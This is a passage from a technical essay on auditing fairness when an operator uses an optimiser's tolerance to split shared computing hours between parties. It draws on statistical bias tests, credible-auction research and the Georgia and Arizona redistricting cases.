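Suppose A and B share 100 hours under the Nash product and agree that the range of hours A could receive may be at most 2 hours wide. The operator starts with a tolerance of 1%, or 25 points of the product, and finds a policy that gives A 52 hours and B 48. This policy's product is 2,496, so the best possible product is at least 2,496, and every acceptable policy must score at least 2,471. A can therefore get between 44.6 and 55.4 hours.

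This range is more than five times too wide. Because its width is proportional to the square root of the tolerance, the operator divides the tolerance by about 30, to 0.03%. If the next run returns a split of 50.3 and 49.7, the same calculation puts A between 49.1 and 50.9 hours, and the operator can stop.

The limits in step 3 need their own certificates. A policy that gives A 50.9 hours shows only that A can get at least that much, so an operator who stopped searching early could make the range look narrower than it is. An upper bound on A's utility prevents this. With ten parties, computing two such bounds for each adds 20 problems per round. The operator can skip them if the attainable set is convex and the square-root bound already gives a narrow enough range.

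Some ranges stay too wide however small the tolerance is. Under the equal-weight sum, for example, A can get anything from 0 to 100 hours at every tolerance. If cutting the tolerance to a quarter of its value barely changes the range, more computing is unlikely to help, and the operator should go straight to the selection rule or lottery.

The test in step 4 depends on the ranges, not on the current policy, so a selector gains little by stopping when a convenient policy appears, because by then every acceptable policy treats the parties almost equally well.

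For problems that an interior-point method can handle, working in stages may waste time. Rothberg started an interior-point solver from a PDHG solution at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. This roughly halved the number of interior-point steps, but the combination failed on 8 of the 43 problems and took almost twice as long overall as an interior-point run from scratch. An operator might as well solve such a problem precisely the first time. Working in stages makes more sense for integer programs, very large problems and models that need costly data. With an integer program, the operator can compute the ranges for the relaxation, which is easier to solve and may overstate the ranges but never understate them.

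### One tolerance for the score or one for each party

The parties could also set limits on individual gains directly. Suppose ten parties each get 10 hours at the Nash optimum. One test could require the product of their gains to be within 1% of the best, and another could require each party to get at least 98% of its gain at the Nash optimum.

The product test lets a selector cut one party's gain by about 13%, while the floors limit that loss to 2%. But the floors let a selector take 2% from each of nine parties and raise the tenth's gain by 18%, to 11.8 hours. This lowers the product by 1.6%, so the product test would reject it. The parties can require both tests, which adds only one linear constraint per party to the optimisation.

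Floors are easier to understand than a tolerance on a product, and they can differ between parties. A hospital might insist on 99% of its gain at the optimum while a university accepts 95%. The parties first have to know what those gains are. Under the Nash product on a convex set, the gains are unique, and a precise solve gives them almost exactly. When several bargains tie, the parties need a selection rule to choose the reference point, because an operator who could choose it freely would also control the floors.

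Percentage tolerances usually protect parties with small gains better than fixed ones do. A one-hour loss is 2% of the gain for a party that gains 50 hours, but 20% for a party that gains 5. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, similarly reject a fixed margin because a loss that is acceptable in a healthy patient may be devastating in a sick one. They instead require the value in each state to stay within a set percentage of the best achievable in that state.

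### Leaving room for human judgement

Even if a tighter tolerance required no extra computation, the parties might want to accept a slightly lower score. Staff may find a deterministic policy easier to follow than a randomised one that scores 0.1% higher, and the model probably doesn't account for that.

Milani Fard and Pineau tested their menus, from which doctors could choose treatments, on data from a trial of more than 4,000 patients with depression. The model had four levels of severity, up to four rounds of treatment and 19 possible treatments. In the second round, the strictly optimal policy offered one treatment for each level of severity. When the tolerance allowed the expected chance of remission to fall to 98% of the best, the menus offered two to four treatments for each level. Finding these menus took 119 seconds instead of 1.4, because a looser tolerance left more combinations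 to search.

Adding a treatment to one menu can use up the tolerance and rule out a treatment on another menu. Whoever draws up the menus therefore decides where the doctor gets a choice.

Milani Fard and Pineau tested the menus on people recruited online rather than doctors. The participants played a game in which they moved between Wikipedia pages, trying to find as many pages containing a given word as they could. Some players saw hints from menus with a 10% tolerance. For three of the four words with enough data, these players did significantly better than players without hints and beat the computer's average. With "marriage", for example, they found 2.63 pages on average, compared with 1.94 for unaided players and 1.88 for the computer. The experiment had no group that saw only the single best action at each step, so we can't tell whether the extra choice helped or whether any good hint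 would have worked as well.

Tang and colleagues applied a similar method to records of 20,940 patients with sepsis. With a 5% margin, half of the health states had more than one acceptable treatment. The estimated value of the resulting policy was 8% below the estimated optimum by one evaluation method and 3% below by another. In some states, very high doses of both fluids and blood-pressure drugs scored about the same as no treatment, possibly because those patients were so ill that neither made much difference. A doctor would still see important differences between those two options.

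The margin has to account for every later choice as well as the current one. Tang and colleagues warn against allowing any action whose value is within 5% of the best, because that value is calculated as if every later decision will be perfect. If the reward comes only at the end and each of ten decisions gives up 5%, the final value can be 40% below the optimum.

Milani Fard and Pineau suggest that a doctor could use a larger tolerance when relying more on personal judgement. A selector with the same freedom could use it to favour a party, so parties who want to leave room for reasons outside the model should fix in advance how much loss in the score they will allow. They should keep this allowance separate from the solver's tolerance, so that the operator can still solve the problem as precisely as is practical.

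The most important safeguard is a floor for each party that every option on the menu must meet, because it limits how much either party can lose even if the person choosing is biased. That person should also be independent of the parties, see each option's practical features but not who gains from it, and write down a reason before learning the utilities. Someone who guesses which option favours A could still choose it every month. If each party gets 50 hours at the optimum and the floor is 98% of that, B would lose up to an hour a month.

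## Detecting a selector who favours one party

B couldn't prove from a single month that the selector favoured A, because the certificate for a policy chosen to help A looks the same as the certificate for one the solver happened to find first.

A single result is still weak evidence. Suppose an honest selector gives A at least 54 of the 100 hours in one month out of ten, while a biased one does so every month. If B initially puts the chance of bias at 5%, one such month should raise it to about 34%, two in a row to 84%, and three to 98%. B needs to know how often an honest selector would produce the same result, which the certificate does not show.

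### The position score

A party's position score is where a policy falls within that party's own range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, as in the version of leximin that ignores units. If A can get between 45 and 55 hours, a policy that gives A 52 hours scores 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Publishing the scores with each certificate shows the parties how the selector has used the tolerance.

The parties should compare each score with what their agreed rule or lottery would produce, rather than assume that 0.5 is neutral. In the data-centre example, the Nash optimum gives the hospital a score of 0.93 and the university 0.18, so a selector who found that optimum exactly would appear to favour the hospital.

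The operator should also publish the width of each range, since a score of 0.9 matters little if the range is only a few minutes wide. The proven bounds on each range need to be tight too, because loose bounds can make an extreme choice look moderate. If the most A could get is 55 hours, but the operator proves only that A's hours must lie between 40 and 60, a policy that gives A 55 hours scores 0.75 instead of 1.

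### Testing a series of choices

Suppose the parties agree on a lottery that spreads A's share evenly between 45 and 55 hours. The variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, so the standard deviation is √(100/12), or 2.89 hours. The average of n independent decisions has a standard error of 2.89/√n hours.

If the selector secretly gives A an extra hour on average, that bias equals three standard errors when

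1 = 3 × 2.89/√n, so n = 75.

An honest selector would exceed that threshold in A's favour about once in 740 tests. A bias of b hours per decision takes about 75/b² decisions to detect, and by then it has moved about 75/b hours from B to A.

| Average bias | Decisions needed | Time at one a month | Hours moved by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 300 | 25 years | 150 |
| 1 hour | 75 | 6 years 3 months | 75 |
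| 2 hours | 19 | 1 year 7 months | 38 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 5 months | 20 |

B therefore loses more to a small bias before it stands out than to a large one. These figures understate how long detection can take, because after 75 decisions a selector with a one-hour bias has only about an even chance of having crossed the threshold. Reaching a 90% chance takes about 153 decisions.

The test eventually works because the total effect of a one-hour bias per decision grows in proportion to the number of decisions, n, while the standard deviation of the total from luck grows with √n. After a year of monthly decisions, the bias has shifted the total by 12 hours and the standard deviation is 10 hours. After 25 years, the shift is 300 hours and the standard deviation is 50.

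Deciding more often speeds up the test. If the parties replace each monthly decision with four weekly ones, and the selector takes the same proportion of each range, 75 decisions take less than a year and a half. This helps only if the weekly results are independent.

### What can break the test

The test relies on knowing what an honest selector would do. If the parties never agreed on a lottery, an even spread is only an assumption, and solvers can strongly favour some solutions without being designed to. The solvers that never admitted the twins would have failed any such test, though nobody had programmed them to exclude anyone.

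The problem may also change from month to month. Position scores put every range on the same scale, so averaging the scores ignores how much is at stake each month. Suppose A's range is 10 hours wide in six months of the year and one hour wide in the other six. A selector can give A a score of 0.8 in the wide months and 0.2 in the narrow ones. The average is a neutral 0.5, yet A ends the year 16.2 hours above the total that the midpoints would give. Adding up the hours instead shows the bias towards A, which amounts to 2.3 standard errors after one year and 3.2 after two.

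Results may be correlated because similar problems lead the solver to similar answers, as Eldridge and O'Neill expected in electricity markets. If each month's result has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous month's, and the correlation halves with each further month, 75 decisions provide only as much information as 25 independent ones. The parties would then need 225 decisions to detect a one-hour bias.

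If the parties test the selector after every decision against a fixed threshold of three standard errors, even an honest selector will eventually cross it. To reduce these false alarms, they can set the test dates in advance or use a higher threshold. They also need a higher threshold if they test many parties separately.

The hardest case is a selector who knows the test and stays just under the threshold. That selector can move a total of nearly

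3 × 2.89 × √n = 8.66√n hours.

The selector can give A almost the full 55 hours for the first three months, then gradually reduce the favour. After a year A is about 30 hours ahead, and after ten years about 95. Without the test, a selector could move 60 hours in the first year and 600 in ten. The test doesn't catch this selector, but it greatly reduces what A can gain over a long period.

### Credible mechanisms

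The parties can also try to design the procedure so that someone would notice a deviation immediately. Akbarpour and Li studied this problem in *Credible Auctions* (2020) for an auctioneer who promises to follow certain rules but communicates with each bidder privately. They call a deviation safe if what each bidder sees has an "innocent explanation", meaning the bidder could have seen the same thing under the rules if the other bidders had valued the item differently. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation gives the auctioneer a better expected result than following the rules.

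In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who bids $100 and has to pay $99 can't tell whether another person bid $99 or the auctioneer invented the bid. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting, elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

A first-price auction avoids this because the winner pays their own bid, so inventing another bid can't raise the price. Akbarpour and Li prove that it is the only credible revenue-maximising auction in which everyone bids once and only the winner pays, assuming that bidders' private values are independent and come from the same well-behaved distribution. But a first-price auction gives bidders a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. An ascending auction is credible and rewards honest bidding, but takes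 several rounds. No revenue-maximising auction in which only the winner pays is credible, rewards honest bidding and takes just one round.

Akbarpour and Li note that the same definition applies to any mediator, such as a school admissions authority. The definition doesn't help if the selector may choose any acceptable policy, because then no choice breaks the rules, so the parties have to agree on a selection rule first.

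Suppose A and B agree to use the acceptable policy that uses the least energy, and each party tells only the operator how much energy its jobs use. B's jobs actually use less, so B should get 55 hours. The operator gives them to A instead and tells B that A's jobs use less energy. B can't rule that out, and A has no reason to complain. An operator who wants to help A therefore has a profitable safe deviation.

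If the parties publish their energy figures at the same time, each can work out the result, and the deviation is no longer safe. A private random draw can also hide a deviation, because the operator can blame luck for any result the lottery allows. Akbarpour and Li show that fixing the outcome of a random draw in advance leaves fewer innocent explanations. Public randomness has much the same effect, provided the parties agree beforehand how to use it.

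*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) proves that an auctioneer with private information can profitably cheat even in an optimal first-price auction, by adjusting the minimum price for a later bidder after seeing earlier bids. The auction still looks normal to each bidder. An operator who tells the parties the upper bound one at a time could similarly adjust it as their reports come in, so the operator should give all parties the same bound at once.

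Parties may not want to publish their utilities because these could reveal a hospital's priorities or a company's plans. Cryptography offers a partial solution. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) builds on a two-round auction in which buyers commit to their bids before revealing them, and adds a way for any buyer to message all the others. This prevents the auctioneer from giving different buyers conflicting information, but the buyers still eventually reveal their bids.

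*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that later researchers extended the two-round auction to cases where the sets of bidders who can win together form a matroid, a fairly simple mathematical structure. They also proved that the auction is not credible beyond those cases. A policy that plans across many states usually has more complicated constraints, so the parties can't assume that these guarantees apply to it.

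### Replaying the choice

If the operator publishes everything that went into a run, an auditor can repeat it and see whether the same policy comes out. The operator should publish the following before the run:

- the world model, the parties' reported utilities and the exact problem file
- the tolerance, the upper bound and the selection rule
- the solver's version and settings, and the type of computer
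- the seed and the stopping rule

The stopping rule should limit the amount of computation rather than elapsed time, so that the auditor can reproduce the stopping point. If some inputs are confidential, the operator can publish a hash of them and show the originals only to the auditor.

Unlike the statistical test, replay can expose a single false report. The auditor doesn't have to replay every decision. If each decision has a 20% chance of being replayed, a selector who departs from the published procedure every month has about a 93% chance of being caught within a year, but one who does so only once has an 80% chance of going undetected.

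The parties have to decide in advance what to do if the auditor's replay produces a different policy from the one the operator reported. Adopting the auditor's result would be better than accepting any reported policy within the tolerance, provided that the auditor has followed the published procedure exactly. An honest operator might cause a mismatch by using a slightly different computer, but if the parties accept every reported policy within the tolerance, replay adds nothing to the certificate.

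Replay cannot detect what the operator did before publishing, such as privately trying nine seeds and keeping the best one for A. Using a public seed that appears after the operator has fixed everything else prevents the operator from choosing among seeds. But replay would still not detect the extra constraint that excluded the twins, a false utility report, or a mistake in the world model.

An auditor can check for some of these problems by rerunning the same model with many other seeds and variable orders. If the reruns give A an average of 50 hours but the published policies average 54, the operator probably chose the seeds. A gap that size would stand out after about five decisions. If the reruns also favour A, the cause is more likely the solver or the way the developer wrote the optimisation problem. A second team could then write its own version from the parties' original agreement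 and compare the results.

### When a court looked behind a tolerance

American courts have had to decide what to do when someone uses a tolerance to favour one side. States redraw their legislative districts after each census, and the districts should have nearly equal populations. If the largest and smallest districts differ by less than 10% of the average population, federal courts presume the map is lawful.

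In 2001 and 2002, Georgia's Democratic majority adopted maps for the state House and Senate, each with a 9.98% population difference between its largest and smallest districts. According to the federal district court's 2004 judgment in *Larios v. Cox*, the available software could have made the districts equal to within one person. The drafters believed that 10% was a safe harbour and stopped equalising once every district was within 5% of the average.

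Putting fewer people in the districts that a party expects to win lets it win more seats with the same number of voters. The court cited these counts.

| Districts | Above average population | Below average population |
|---|---|---|
| House, Republican-leaning | 50 | 13 |
| House, Democratic-leaning | 22 | 59 |
| Senate, Republican-leaning | 19 | 7 |
| Senate, Democratic-leaning | 8 | 22 |

If each district were an independent choice, the difference between the parties would be about six standard errors in the House and three and a half in the Senate. But the districts weren't independent, because moving people out of one puts them into another. Republican-leaning suburbs had also grown fastest, so drafters who made as few changes as possible might have produced a similar pattern.

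The court also had testimony from the main drafter of the House map that her job was to keep rural south Georgia from losing more than seven seats. The map placed 37 of the 74 Republican members in districts with other sitting members, but only 9 of the 105 Democrats.

The judges ruled that the 10% figure only determines who has to prove their case. They struck down both maps because the population differences were used to favour certain regions and protect Democratic incumbents. They didn't decide whether treating 10% as a safe harbour would be unlawful without that favouritism. They upheld Georgia's map for the US Congress, where the largest and smallest districts differed by 72 people. The main drafter of the state House map, who also worked on the congressional map, testified that she could have drawn a nearly equal congressional map in a day, and that it could have split fewer voting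 precincts. But the politicians had already settled the outlines of their map, and evening out its districts would have meant splitting more precincts or dividing them along less recognisable boundaries. The judges accepted this as a legitimate reason for the small differences.

The Supreme Court affirmed the decision against the state maps in *Cox v. Larios* (2004). The Arizona map challenged in *Harris v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2016) had a population difference of 8.8%, up from 4.07% in the first draft, and again the Democratic-leaning districts tended to have fewer people. But the commission's records showed that it had made the changes mainly to comply with the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters, and the justices unanimously upheld the map.

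The justices said that challengers to a difference below 10% must show that illegitimate reasons probably predominated, and will succeed "only rarely, in unusual cases". Election Law Blog noted that the ruling distinguished the Georgia case without overruling it. The legal journalist Amy Howe wrote at the time that the ruling left open how serious the misconduct has to be.

The two state cases had similar numerical patterns but different explanations. Parties to an AI policy should therefore treat a suspicious run of position scores as a reason to ask questions. They should also require the selector to record its reasons when it makes each choice, because those are harder to tailor to a complaint than an explanation written afterwards.

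The comparison is limited because the Georgia judges could examine well over a hundred districts in a single map, while a two-party bargain gives only one position score for each party per decision. The judges could also hear the drafters testify under oath and apply a constitutional rule against favouritism. Parties to a private agreement may have neither sworn testimony nor such a rule unless their agreement provides for them.

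The parties can include a clause stating that the tolerance is there to save computing and that nobody may use it to favour a party. Without such a clause, a selector could answer as a New York politician's spokesperson did when asked about districts at the edge of the permitted range: "It's legal, what more do you want?" *Federal court strikes down Georgia legislative districting plan*, an advocacy page from Prisoners of the Census, repeats the remark. The parties can also reverse the burden of proof, so that the selector has to explain why a party's average score has crossed an agreed threshold.
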